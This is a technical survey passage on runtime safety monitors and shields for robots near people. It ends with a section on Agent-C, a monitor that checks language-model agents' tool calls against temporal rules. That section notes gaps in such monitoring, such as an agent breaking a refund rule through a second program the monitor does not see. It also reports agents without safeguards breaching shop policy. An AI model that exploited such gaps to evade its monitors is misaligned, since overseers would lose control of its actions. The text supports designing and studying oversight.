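Sixteen people walked three routes each, which gave 48 recordings. The simulation replayed them to compare the adaptive robot with one whose confidence in its model was fixed high (β = 10) and one whose confidence was fixed low (β = 0.05).

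- On a straight walk to a known goal, the three robots performed about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while both others came closer to the person. It also reached its goal sooner.
- When people visited two known goals and then an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

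The second result shows that always distrusting the model does not guarantee safety, perhaps because the robot then predicted aimless wandering, while the people were walking with a purpose. But the people in these tests departed from the model only mildly, taking a detour or turning towards an unexpected place at walking pace. Their movements were recorded beforehand, so they could not react to the quadcopter. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person, as a demonstration.

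### People who respond to the robot

The model of Fisac and colleagues assumes that people ignore the robot. Because drivers do brake for a merging car, a robot using this model in traffic is either overly cautious or has permanently low confidence in its model. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the robot simultaneously infer the driver's role and β, its confidence in the role-based model as a whole. The driver is either a "leader", who expects the robot to give way, or a "follower", who accommodates it.

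The belief then determines what a worst-case shield has to guard against:

1. The robot computes the probability of many possible trajectories for the other car over the next two seconds, weighted by its belief about role and β.
2. It discards the trajectories with a probability below 0.001.
3. It takes the hardest braking, acceleration and steering that occur in the rest as the limits on the other driver.
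4. It looks up the set of states from which a driver within these limits could force a collision. At the edge of that set, a safety controller takes over.

This avoids the random-walk problem. When trust in the model is low, the shield discards no trajectory as too unlikely, so it guards against everything the other car can physically do.

Tian and colleagues simulated 20 interactions for each kind of driver in each of two traffic situations. The table gives the average number of time steps in which the safety controller took over.

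| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case shield | Roundabout, adaptive shield | Highway, worst-case shield | Highway, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imprecisely | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred under either shield. Two further roundabout tests each removed one part of the method. Without β, the robot relied completely on its model of roles and collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. Without the roles, it had no collisions with a cooperative driver, but the controller took over in 24.7 time steps, about as often as with the worst-case shield.

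The first of these tests is the best evidence in this literature that a robot with a narrow model needs to check it. The full method's record of 20 interactions without a collision is weaker evidence, since it is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 14%. The distracted driver held the same controls throughout, so the robot could recognise the problem from the start. A driver who cooperates and then suddenly looks at a phone would be a harder test.

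On 200 recorded interactions between real drivers, the adaptive shield classified fewer situations as unsafe than the worst-case shield did. But the drivers entered states that the adaptive shield would have forbidden, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that it is still too cautious.

### Updating reachable sets in milliseconds

Tian and colleagues computed a bank of unsafe sets in advance because solving for a new one takes too long while driving. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) instead trains a neural network that produces the other car's reachable set in about 0.004 seconds for any limits on its steering and acceleration. The limits come from Trajectron++, a learned predictor that outputs a bell curve over the driver's controls. When the driver does something to which the predictor gave a low probability, the confidence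 β in the predictor falls and the bell curve widens.

The two test cases came from recorded traffic and involved a robot car approaching an intersection at 21 m/s. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane, while the predictor had forecast that the driver's car would stay put or creep forward. With β, the robot car detected the danger 52.5 m before the stop line and stopped with gentle braking of 4.2 m/s². Without β, it detected the danger about two seconds later, 10.5 m before the line, braked as hard as it could and hit the other car. In the other case, a driver ran a stop sign. The robot car detected the danger 47.8 m before the line with β and 5.8 m before it without β, and again crashed only without β.

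These cases show the benefit of early detection, but not how often it succeeds. Nakamura and Bansal chose the two scenes because they expected the predictor to fail there, and tuned the lowest value of β by hand until both ended safely. They also cut each bell curve to the central 7.5% of its probability to keep the reachable sets small. At the lowest trust, the curve is about 5.8 times as wide, but the remaining range covers only about 41% of the original curve's probability. A driver can therefore leave the set without doing anything unlikely under the predictor. Containment also depends on the accuracy of the neural network that approximates the sets.

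### Deriving the test from a safety proof

In ModelPlex, the designer first proves that a model of the whole system is safe, then derives a test of whether the real system behaves like the model. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a water tank whose level x must never exceed m. A controller measures the level at least every ε seconds and sets the net flow f. In the model, the controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε litres per second, and the level changes by f·t in t seconds.

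Suppose the limit is 100 litres, the tank holds 98, and the controller measures at least every 4 seconds. The highest permitted flow is then 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to turn the model into three checks, each a formula that a computer can quickly evaluate on measured values:

- The controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the valves. A flow of 0.8 fails, and a default action with a safety proof replaces it.
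- The model monitor compares successive measurements. After 2 seconds at 0.25 litres per second, the level should be 98.5. A reading of 99 fails, although the tank is not overflowing.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a command would remain safe until the next measurement even if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

Checking the safety rule itself would be simpler but useless as a warning, because when that check fails the tank has already overflowed.

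The same kind of test works when the model limits a person's speed to u. Between two measurements t seconds apart, the person may move at most u·t. At 1.6 m/s and 0.1 s, the limit is 0.16 m, and a runner at 3 m/s exceeds it immediately. If each measured position may be wrong by 5 cm, the test has to allow another 0.1 m. The same errors can also make a movement look 0.1 m shorter than it was, so only speeds above 3.6 m/s are certain to fail, and the runner may pass. Comparing positions half a second apart lowers this threshold to 2 m/s, but detection takes longer. Mitsch and Platzer note that monitors for exact models would trigger the fallback too often, so the model has to include the expected errors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose true state the sensors cannot fully reveal.

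### What a passed test proves

The theorem behind the model monitor is that the system's current state is safe if the system started in a permitted state and every transition observed so far fits the model. The earlier containment argument relied on the assumption that everything the person might do fits the model. The monitor instead checks, one transition at a time, whether what the person has done so far fits it.

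The theorem covers only the present state. The person's behavior may stop fitting the model a moment after passing the test, or it may stop fitting and then fit again between two measurements. The prediction monitor covers these cases only up to the deviation that the designer allowed for.

Later work reduced how much the designer has to assume. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the program that runs on the machine and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors check during operation. A follow-up, *A Formal Safety Net* (2019), acknowledges that some guarantees are lost when that check fails.

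### What is left when the test fails

When a test fails, ModelPlex starts a fail-safe action taken from the verified model, such as closing the inflow. If the prediction monitor passed at the previous step and the deviation stayed within its bound, the state is still safe when the test fails, and the fail-safe action starts in time. If nothing limits the deviation, Mitsch and Platzer promise only a best effort and consider a guarantee impossible.

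Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, apply the monitors to learned agents and respond to a failure differently. Their method, justified speculative control, works as follows at each step:

1. The model monitor checks whether the last transition fits the model.
2. If it does, the agent may choose only among actions that the controller monitor approves.
3. If it doesn't, the agent may choose any action at all.

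As long as the model monitor never fails, the safety proof covers the agent during and after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. The argument for step 3 is that once the model is wrong, its list of safe actions is no longer justified and may not include the best response. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that the model describes. This reduced the number of unsafe states in simulations of a car's adaptive cruise control, though they call their experiments preliminary.

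Step 3 is hard to defend near people because it removes the shield exactly when somebody has done something unexpected, and gives control to a policy that has probably seen few such moments in training. Braking has no proof behind it then either, but it usually reduces the energy of a collision. A designer could let the agent speculate in simulators and use a fixed fail-safe action wherever people are present.

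### Detection comes after departure

Trust updates and model monitors react only to what the person has already done. Until they react, the robot keeps acting on a model that no longer holds. Safety then depends on a backup action that still works when they detect the mismatch.

Let D be the detection delay, the time from the person's departure from the model to the start of the backup action's reaction time. It includes the wait for the next measurement, the sensor's own delay, and however many observations the robot needs before it changes its mind. Let S be the time the robot then needs to react and stop, and T the time from the departure until the person could reach the robot. The condition is

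D + S ≤ T.

For a robot moving at speed v towards a person who may now approach at speed w, this becomes a condition on the gap at the moment of departure:

gap ≥ (v + w)·D + (stopping gap for a person at speed w).

The robot in the earlier stopping example moves at 1 m/s and needs a gap of 2.15 m to stop in time for somebody running at 3 m/s. With a detection delay of 0.2 s, the gap must be at least 2.95 m when the person starts to run, and with a delay of 0.5 s it must be at least 4.15 m. A shield that assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s lets the gap shrink to 1.31 m before it stops the robot. If the person starts to run at that point, the robot can't stop in time even if the run is detected instantly.

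The robot would have to keep a gap of 2.95 m at all times to be safe whenever a person might start running, which is more than the 2.15 m it would need if the shield assumed from the start that people might run. Monitoring therefore saves no space if the guarantee has to cover every departure from the model at every moment, but it saves space if departures usually begin at a distance or can be detected before they become dangerous.

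The U-turn was a departure of this kind. At 21 m/s, the robot car needed 22 m to stop when braking as hard as it could. The version with β detected the problem 52.5 m from the line and could have detected it 1.4 seconds later and still stopped in time. The version without β detected it about half a second too late to stop. The method had time to work because the other driver began the turn from a standstill and moved slowly.

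The condition also presupposes that stopping helps. In the corridor, a visitor who ran from the door left the robot in cell 1 with no safe action in its table. A monitor would report that run at the first measurement, but the robot could do nothing useful with the report. The designer has to keep the robot out of such positions beforehand, which requires a second, wider model of what people may do when their behavior no longer fits the first.

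An agent can depend less on fast detection by starting with the wide model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields that become more permissive as the agent gathers knowledge during operation. An expert proves safety once for a model with open parameters, and the agent fills these in with statistically sound estimates. If the estimates arrive late, the agent is slower but still safe. With people, this works best for properties that stay fixed, such as a wheelchair user's top speed. A visitor who has walked slowly for a minute can still break into a run, and a shield that has become more permissive by then must again detect the change in time to stop the agent.

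## What makes a monitor's verdict sound

Many rules concern only what the agent does, and a monitor can check them without any model of people. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot must not enter the corridor until an operator at the ward desk confirms. To check this, the monitor needs the times when the robot entered and the operator confirmed, but not how fast visitors walk.

Temporal logic defines its formulas over infinite sequences of events, but a monitor has read only a finite trace. A sound verdict must be true of the whole execution, including the part that hasn't happened yet.

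### Three verdicts

A monitor's verdict is true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, false if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that having only two verdicts would be misleading. A monitor limited to "satisfied" and "violated" would have to choose one for a robot waiting in its bay, although the robot may still enter without permission a second later.

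Under this definition, a verdict of true or false is permanent, because every continuation of an extended trace is also a continuation of the original trace. The verdict also comes as early as logically possible. For example, if a specification requires the robot both to enter the corridor eventually and never to enter it, the verdict is false before the robot moves.

According to Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), classical monitoring assumes that the monitor sees every relevant event and that the system might produce any sequence of events. Because the second assumption rules out no sequence, containment cannot fail, and the verdicts hold whatever the learned agent or the people around it do.

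### The monitor for one rule

The rule for the corridor is ¬enter U confirm, meaning "no entry until confirmation". It has the same form as an example from Bauer and colleagues, in which a program must not start parallel threads before it finishes initialising. The monitor is an automaton with three states, one for each verdict.

| Current verdict | Neither event | Entry without confirmation | Confirmation |
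|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | undecided | false | true |
| False | false | false | false |
| True | true | true | true |

Here is the automaton on two traces:

| Step | First trace | Verdict | Second trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot waits | undecided | robot waits | undecided |
| 2 | robot waits | undecided | robot enters | false |
| 3 | operator confirms | true | operator confirms | false |
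| 4 | robot enters | true | robot leaves | false |

The late confirmation in the second trace does not change the verdict. But if entry and confirmation happen in the same step, the verdict is true, because "until" forbids entry only in the steps before the confirmation. So with one reading per second, a robot that enters 0.2 s into a step and receives confirmation at 0.8 s passes.

The first trace also shows that the verdict stays true after one confirmation, even if the robot enters fifty more times without asking. If the hospital wants a confirmation for each crossing, the rule has to forbid entry after every return to the bay until a new confirmation arrives. A monitor can report that the robot has broken this rule, but it can never report that the rule will always hold.

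Bauer and colleagues show how to construct such monitors automatically for any formula:

1. Translate the formula and its negation into two automata that read endless sequences.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which at least one acceptable endless run is still possible.
3. Follow both automata along the trace. If the formula's automaton can no longer be in a marked state, the verdict is false. If the negation's automaton can't, the verdict is true. Otherwise it is undecided.

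In the worst case, the finished table grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential by computing the possible states while the monitor runs instead of storing the whole table.

### Rules that never get a verdict

Tumova and colleagues list "every request is eventually answered", or G (request → F answer), among the useful patterns for robots. A monitor's verdict on this rule is always undecided, because any finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that violates it. The rule holds if someone answers all open requests in the next step and no more requests follow. It fails if one more request arrives and nobody ever answers it.

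Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no further events can lead to a verdict of true or false, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly traces. For the request rule, even the empty trace is ugly. With other rules, a trace can become ugly later. For example, a rule might require the robot to report its position either in the second step or infinitely often. A report in the second step makes the verdict true, but without one, the monitor can never reach a verdict.

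Monitorability means only that a verdict remains possible. "The robot eventually reaches the far side" is monitorable because the robot could still arrive, but if it never does, the verdict stays undecided forever. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) reports that a wide range of formulas are not monitorable even in this weak sense, and proposes a different semantics under which more formulas become monitorable.

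A deadline is a simpler repair. If the rule demands an answer within five steps, a request at step 10 with no answer by step 15 makes the verdict false. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes the same repair for access to a shared resource, where "nobody waits for ever" becomes a safety property once the wait has a fixed maximum. A deadline makes the rule stricter, because an answer at step 16 would have satisfied the original. The designer also has to choose the deadline, which the original rule did not specify.

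### Detecting a violation and preventing it

In the second trace, the verdict becomes false when the robot is already in the corridor. To prevent the entry, a mechanism must receive the "enter" command before the motors do and be able to block it.

Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. The proof rests on three limits:

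- The mechanism sees one execution, so the policy must judge each execution on its own.
- The mechanism does not know what comes next, and the program may end at any moment. It must therefore stop a trace that breaks the policy now, even if later steps would have put things right.
- The mechanism must reject a bad execution after finitely many steps.

A ban on sending messages after reading a file passes all three tests, and a two-state automaton can enforce it. A ban on leaking information fails the first test, because whether an observer can infer a secret from a program's output depends on what the program would have output in other executions, which the mechanism does not observe. Existing mechanisms against leaks instead enforce a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless executions.

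Schneider also points out that these mechanisms cannot enforce some safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine his framework by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. This distinction is crucial near people. The hospital's mechanism can prevent the robot from entering, but not a visitor from stepping onto the track. "The robot is never in the corridor while a person is on the track" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a violation immediately, but blocking the robot's next command is then too late, so a shield has to block earlier commands. The passage of time is also only observable. If an answer is due by a deadline, stopping the robot just before the deadline expires does not produce the answer.

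Terminating a system to enforce a policy also works only if the stopped system does no harm. In Schneider's framework, ruling out more executions never breaks a safety property, so several mechanisms can run together and enforce all their policies. This suits software that can be ended, but a robot that stops in the middle of a corridor is still in the way of the person walking towards it.

A monitor that can change a sequence of actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop it. Edit automata, which model monitors that suppress and insert actions, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a sale in which a customer must not pay without receiving the service. If the customer pays first, a monitor that can only stop the sale must do so at the payment, since the service might never follow. An editing monitor can hold the payment until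 the seller has delivered the service, then release it.

The corridor monitor could likewise hold an early "enter" command until the operator confirms. But the command can become dangerous while it waits, for example if someone walks up to the track, so the shield has to check it again before releasing it. A braking command cannot wait, just as the traffic lights in the first work on shields needed a correction within the same step.

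### Warning before a violation

An exact monitor with accurate data never raises a false alarm, but it often warns late. If the rule is to stay at least 1 m from people, the verdict turns false only when the distance is already below 1 m. A predictive monitor estimates how the trace will continue and can warn seconds earlier. Its verdict is probabilistic, and the next measurement may overturn it. The prediction also depends on an assumption about how people move, which an exact monitor does not need.

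To predict violations, a monitor must measure how close a trace is to a violation as well as detect whether one has occurred. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides a way to do this. It describes continuous signals, such as a distance, and its operators have time intervals in seconds. Tumova and colleagues define its basic statement as μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the state x. The operator G with the interval [0, 4] means "at all times in the next four seconds", and F with the same interval means "at some time in the next four seconds".

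Every formula has a robustness score ρ:

- for a basic statement, ρ is the value μ(x);
- for "not φ", it is minus the score of φ;
- for "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two scores;
- for G, it is the lowest score of the inner formula in the interval;
- for F, it is the highest.

A signal satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 m from a visitor for four seconds and come within 0.5 m of its goal at some point during that time.

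| Time | Distance to visitor | Score for distance | Distance to goal | Score for goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | 2.0 | 4.0 m | −3.5 |
| 1 s | 2.2 m | 1.2 | 3.1 m | −2.6 |
| 2 s | 1.4 m | 0.4 | 2.2 m | −1.7 |
| 3 s | 1.2 m | 0.2 | 1.2 m | −0.7 |
| 4 s | 1.9 m | 0.9 | 0.1 m | 0.4 |

The first requirement scores 0.2, the lowest value in its column, and the second scores 0.4, the highest in its column. The whole rule therefore scores 0.2, the lower of the two. At these five moments, the visitor could have been up to 0.2 m closer without a violation.

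The score covers only the moments when readings are taken. If readings are one second apart, a robot moving at 1 m/s and a visitor walking at 1.6 m/s can approach each other by up to 1.3 m and separate again between readings, so a score of 0.2 does not prove that they stayed at least 1 m apart. With ten readings a second, they can approach by at most 0.13 m before separating again, so a score of 0.2 is enough. This argument assumes a limit on the visitor's speed, so even a verdict about the past can depend on a model of people when the signal is continuous.

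### A margin on the predicted score

Conformal prediction, the method that turns past prediction errors into a margin, can make a predictive STL monitor's verdict hold with a stated probability. The monitor works as follows:

1. A predictor forecasts the visitor's path for the next four seconds, and the monitor computes the score of that forecast.
2. For each of n recorded encounters, the designer calculates by how much the forecast score exceeded the score of what actually happened.
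3. From these errors the designer takes a margin C.
4. The monitor reports that the rule will hold only if the forecast score is greater than C.

With 19 recordings and a target of 95%, the margin C is the largest error. If C is 0.4 m, a forecast score of 0.6 m gives a positive verdict, but a score of 0.3 m does not. One margin covers all four seconds because the score reduces the whole path to a single number.

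The designer could instead put a margin around each predicted position. With 20 positions and a total permitted error of 5%, each margin may miss the visitor's actual position with a probability of at most 0.25%, which requires at least 399 recordings. The resulting regions show where the visitor may be, so the monitor can use them for other rules without new calibration.

The 95% guarantee means that the forecast score exceeds the true one by more than C in at most 5% of all encounters. If the monitor gives a positive verdict in only one encounter out of ten, up to half of those verdicts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

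The guarantee also requires new encounters to resemble the recorded ones. If no event's probability differs by more than ε between the two populations, the probability of staying within the margin can fall by at most ε. To keep 95% when ε is 3%, the designer calibrates for 98%, which takes at least 49 recordings. If ε is 5% or more, no finite margin is certain to be enough. The designer cannot determine ε from the old recordings alone, so must estimate it from new data or assume a value.

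Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two causes of such differences. The agent may have a new policy that takes it into different situations, or its sensors and classifier may respond differently in the same situation. The hospital robot would face the first problem after retraining and the second when the corridor gets new lighting. Conformal prediction has been extended to several kinds of shift, but Scarbro and Mangal note that these extensions produce sets of possible outcomes, not the error rates for each state that their shield requires.

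### From the corridor to the trace

Proofs about an exact monitor apply only to the trace it reads. For its verdict to be true of the corridor too, every relevant event must reach the monitor correctly labeled, and the verdict must come in time.

The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* describe the strict form of the first requirement, a reference monitor, which gets control at every event the policy mentions, can block the event, and cannot be tampered with. Suppose the robot in the second trace enters through a service door that has no sensor. The monitor reads "wait, wait, confirm" and its verdict becomes true. Because verdicts are permanent, this one lost event makes the monitor wrong for ever. Losing the confirmation instead would cause a false alarm.

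If the designer knows which events are invisible, the monitor can allow for them. In Bollig's version, the verdict is true only if the formula holds in all of the system model's executions that match the monitor's observations. In one of his examples, an invisible error always leads to a visible recovery mode, so the monitor can infer the error from the recovery. If executions with and without the error produce the same visible events, no monitor can distinguish them. Even when a visible sign always follows the error, there may be no limit on how long it takes to appear.

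*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that cannot observe everything. One such verdict means that the monitor cannot determine whether the formula holds but will never detect a violation. A designer could treat that verdict as a reason to add a sensor.

Timing matters most when the monitor has to prevent something. If the motors execute "enter" at once and the monitor rejects the command 0.3 s later, a robot moving at 1 m/s is already 30 cm inside the corridor. The designer can make the motors wait for the monitor, but should then let braking commands bypass the monitor.

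Correct naming is the hardest condition to meet near people. A neural network has to decide from a camera image whether "a person is on the track" is true, and it sometimes makes mistakes. When it does, the automaton checks the rule correctly, but against a false description of the corridor.

### Shielding with a fallible classifier

Scarbro and Mangal build a shield that accounts for these mistakes. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state s. The agent instead receives an observation o, here the classifier's output, with probability Z(o | s). It uses its observations and actions to compute a belief b, which gives a probability b(s) for every state.

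Nobody knows the values of Z exactly, so Scarbro and Mangal estimate them from labelled examples and put a Clopper-Pearson interval around each one. This makes the model an interval POMDP. These error rates are defined separately for each state, so a new policy that visits some states more often does not change them. New lighting can change them, and the intervals from the old data may then be wrong.

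The method starts from an ordinary shield, which lists the permitted actions for each true state. During operation it works like this:

1. Compute a range of beliefs large enough to contain every belief that fits the observations and the intervals.
2. For each action, find the belief in this range that gives the lowest probability that the ordinary shield would permit the action.
3. Permit the action if this lowest probability is at least a threshold β.

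The exact set of beliefs would become too complicated after a few steps, so the shield uses linear programming to compute a simpler set that contains it. Enlarging the set can only remove permitted actions, as is also true of the reachable sets of a robot arm.

Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, which could stand for "track clear" and "person on track". Before the next image, the belief that the track is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier then outputs "clear". It does so with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the track really is clear and 0.2 to 0.4 when someone is on it. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new belief is

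0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks an action that is safe only on a clear track. A shield that used the middle of each range would compute a belief of about 0.73 and permit it.

### A guarantee that shrinks with every step

Let γ be the lowest probability that an action permitted by the ordinary shield keeps the system in its safe set for one more step. If the true error rates lie in the intervals, the shield picks such an action with probability at least β, so each step stays safe with probability at least βγ. Over H steps, the theorem guarantees a safety probability of at least

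(βγ)ᴴ.

The intervals contain the true rates with a confidence that the designer chooses, and the guarantee holds with that confidence.

With β and γ both at 0.99, the bound for 100 steps is about 0.13. To get a useful bound over that many steps, the shield would have to assign one state a probability close to 1 before every action. This is rarely possible with a classifier whose error rates are like those in the example.

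Scarbro and Mangal read the theorem as a design certificate for a limited number of steps. They acknowledge the bound can become vacuous over longer runs even when measured safety remains high. They ran simulations on TaxiNet, in which an aircraft must follow the centre line of a runway using a camera, and on Obstacle, a grid whose 50 states produce only three different observations. The runs lasted 20 and 25 steps. In both models γ was 1, so the bound was β to the power H. The table gives the results for β = 0.95, with 200 runs in each row. The error rates were either random values within the intervals or values an optimiser chose to cause failures.

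| Test | Guaranteed safety | Runs without failure | Runs that got stuck | Runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, random error rates | 36% | 66% | 26.5% | 39.5% |
| TaxiNet, adversarial error rates | 36% | 73% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Obstacle, random error rates | 28% | 94% | 81% | 13% |
| Obstacle, adversarial error rates | 28% | 92% | 79% | 13% |

The bound is pessimistic, but the measured safety is not high either. On TaxiNet, about three runs in ten ended in failure. On Obstacle, failures were rare mainly because the shield blocked every action in about 80% of runs. Scarbro and Mangal count such runs as free of failure because a blocked agent need not leave the safe set. A robot among moving people would need a safe backup action when the shield blocks all others.

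Allowing for uncertain error rates still reduced failures. When Scarbro and Mangal tuned each shield for its lowest failure rate, with random error rates, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of TaxiNet runs, compared with 35.5% for a shield that treated the estimated rates as exact. On Obstacle, the interval shield failed in 6% of runs and the other in 16%, but the interval shield got stuck in 80% and the other in 52%. In a separate comparison on TaxiNet, a conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

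The extra caution also takes time to compute. The interval shield ran orders of magnitude slower than the simpler ones and was impractical on the two larger test problems. One of these was balancing a pole on a cart. The interval shield would hardly have helped there, because the observations nearly identified the state and about 97% to 99% of runs finished safely with every shield that Scarbro and Mangal could test.

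None of the tests involved people, and the method assumes that the designer knows the exact transition probabilities between states. In the hospital corridor, those probabilities would include the human model. If that model leaves out running, the shield may permit the robot to set off in front of a visitor who is about to run, even when it has the visitor's exact position.

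## Monitoring language-model agents against written rules

A monitor for an agent that works through software receives the agent's actions as text in a fixed format. This makes its first step easier than that of the monitor in the hospital corridor, which depends on a camera to recognise a person on the track.

A language model is a program trained to continue text in small pieces called tokens. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in an agreed format. A surrounding program recognises this tool call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The trace is the ordered sequence of calls and their results. People appear in it only through what they type and the records a company keeps about them.

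### One refund request, call by call

Suppose an online shop has the rule "no refund before the customer's identity is verified". A customer asks for a refund on order 17, which belongs to customer 5. The monitor sits between the model and the tools, checking every proposed call.

| Proposed call | Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Refund order 17 | blocked, because the trace contains no identity check | the agent asks for an email address |
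| Find the customer with this email address | allowed | the tool returns "customer 5" |
| Refund order 17 | allowed | the shop pays |
| Refund order 18, which belongs to customer 9 | depends on the exact rule | |

The rule, read literally, allows the last call because the agent has verified an identity. The corridor rule "no entry until confirmation" had the same weakness, because one confirmation satisfied it permanently. The shop presumably wants the agent to have verified the identity of the order's owner. A monitor for that rule has to compare the customer number the lookup returned with the owner of order 18. Plain linear temporal logic would need a separate formula for every combination of customer and order.

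### A rule language for tool calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a monitor called Agent-C with a rule language for such comparisons. Each event in its trace records the tool, its arguments, the tool's output, and any facts that the monitor read from the shop's database just before the call. The language has five basic patterns:

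- **Before:** if the agent calls one tool, it must have called another tool earlier.
- **After:** if the agent calls one tool, it must call another tool later.
- **Seq:** the agent must make two given calls in a given order.
- **Forall:** every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- **Exists:** at least one call to a tool must meet a condition.

The refund rule is a "before" rule with a condition on the data:

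∀t [ refund(o) at t → ∃t′ < t ( lookup at t′ ∧ output(t′) = owner(o) ) ].

Before the agent refunds an order o, a lookup must have returned the owner of o. This version blocks the refund of order 18. Rules may refer only to the outputs of earlier calls, because later outputs are not yet available when the monitor checks a call.

To check a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for a way to make all the formulas true, to determine whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules. The trace counts as compliant if one exists, so Agent-C blocks a call when the three-valued verdict from the previous section would become "false".

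The check is part of the process by which the model writes a call:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, such as a word where a number belongs, the model goes back and rewrites only that argument.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the database facts that the rules mention.
3. The solver checks the trace with the new call added.
4. If the trace is still compliant, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another.
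5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error message, which the model reads before its next attempt.

Agent-C can go back to the middle of a call only if it has access to the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which commercial providers do not offer. With their models, it waits for the finished call and, if the call breaks a rule, prompts the model again from the beginning. Both versions enforce the same rules, but in a test on retail tasks with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, prompting again raised the output from about 360 to 600 tokens per model run and lowered the share of successful tasks from 42.1% to 36.5%.

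### What the theorem covers

The soundness theorem states that if the trace so far complies with the rules and Agent-C passes a tool call, the trace with that call added also complies. This follows because Agent-C passes a call only after the solver has found the extended trace compliant. If the solver doesn't finish within two minutes, the call fails. Applying the theorem to each call in turn, starting from an empty trace, extends the guarantee to the whole session.

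The premise that the trace so far complies with the rules can fail. If two rules contradict each other, even the empty trace has no acceptable continuation, and Agent-C blocks every call. If the shop adds a rule during a session that the agent has already broken, no later event can repair the trace, so Agent-C blocks all further calls, even harmless ones. The premise also covers only the recorded trace, so if the agent can issue refunds through a second program that Agent-C does not monitor, it can break a refund rule while the trace still complies.

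Rules that require a later action, such as "close every file you open", need a further theorem because they cannot be broken while the session is still running. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally has satisfied all its rules. If the model stops while a file is still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error status, and the theorem does not apply.

Agent-C's check is also weaker than a shield's. The corridor shield checks whether the robot can stay safe whatever the person does, but Agent-C checks only whether some acceptable future exists. For "before" rules this makes no difference, since the agent can always refrain from the call. But suppose the agent must send a receipt after every payment, and may send it only to an address the customer has confirmed. Agent-C lets the agent take the payment first, because the customer might still confirm an address. If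 the customer leaves the chat instead, the agent can no longer comply. A shield that treated the customer as an opponent would make the agent get a confirmed address before taking the payment.

### Compliance and completed tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which measures whether an agent completes customer-service tasks while following a written policy. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and another language model plays the customer. In the table, "compliant" is the share of runs without a breach of policy, and "successful" is the share in which the agent complied and completed the task. AgentSpec is another rule-based monitor, and DynaGuard is a language model that checks each call against the policy's English text.

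| Model and safeguard | Retail, compliant | Retail, successful | Airline, compliant | Airline, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
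| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Perfect compliance with the encoded rules follows from the theorem, so those scores mainly confirm that the software works. The success rates are more informative, because they show that blocking calls did not stop the agents from finishing their tasks. However, a run counts as successful only if it complied, so part of the gain may come from tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed by breaking a rule. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's scores depend on the quality of those rules.

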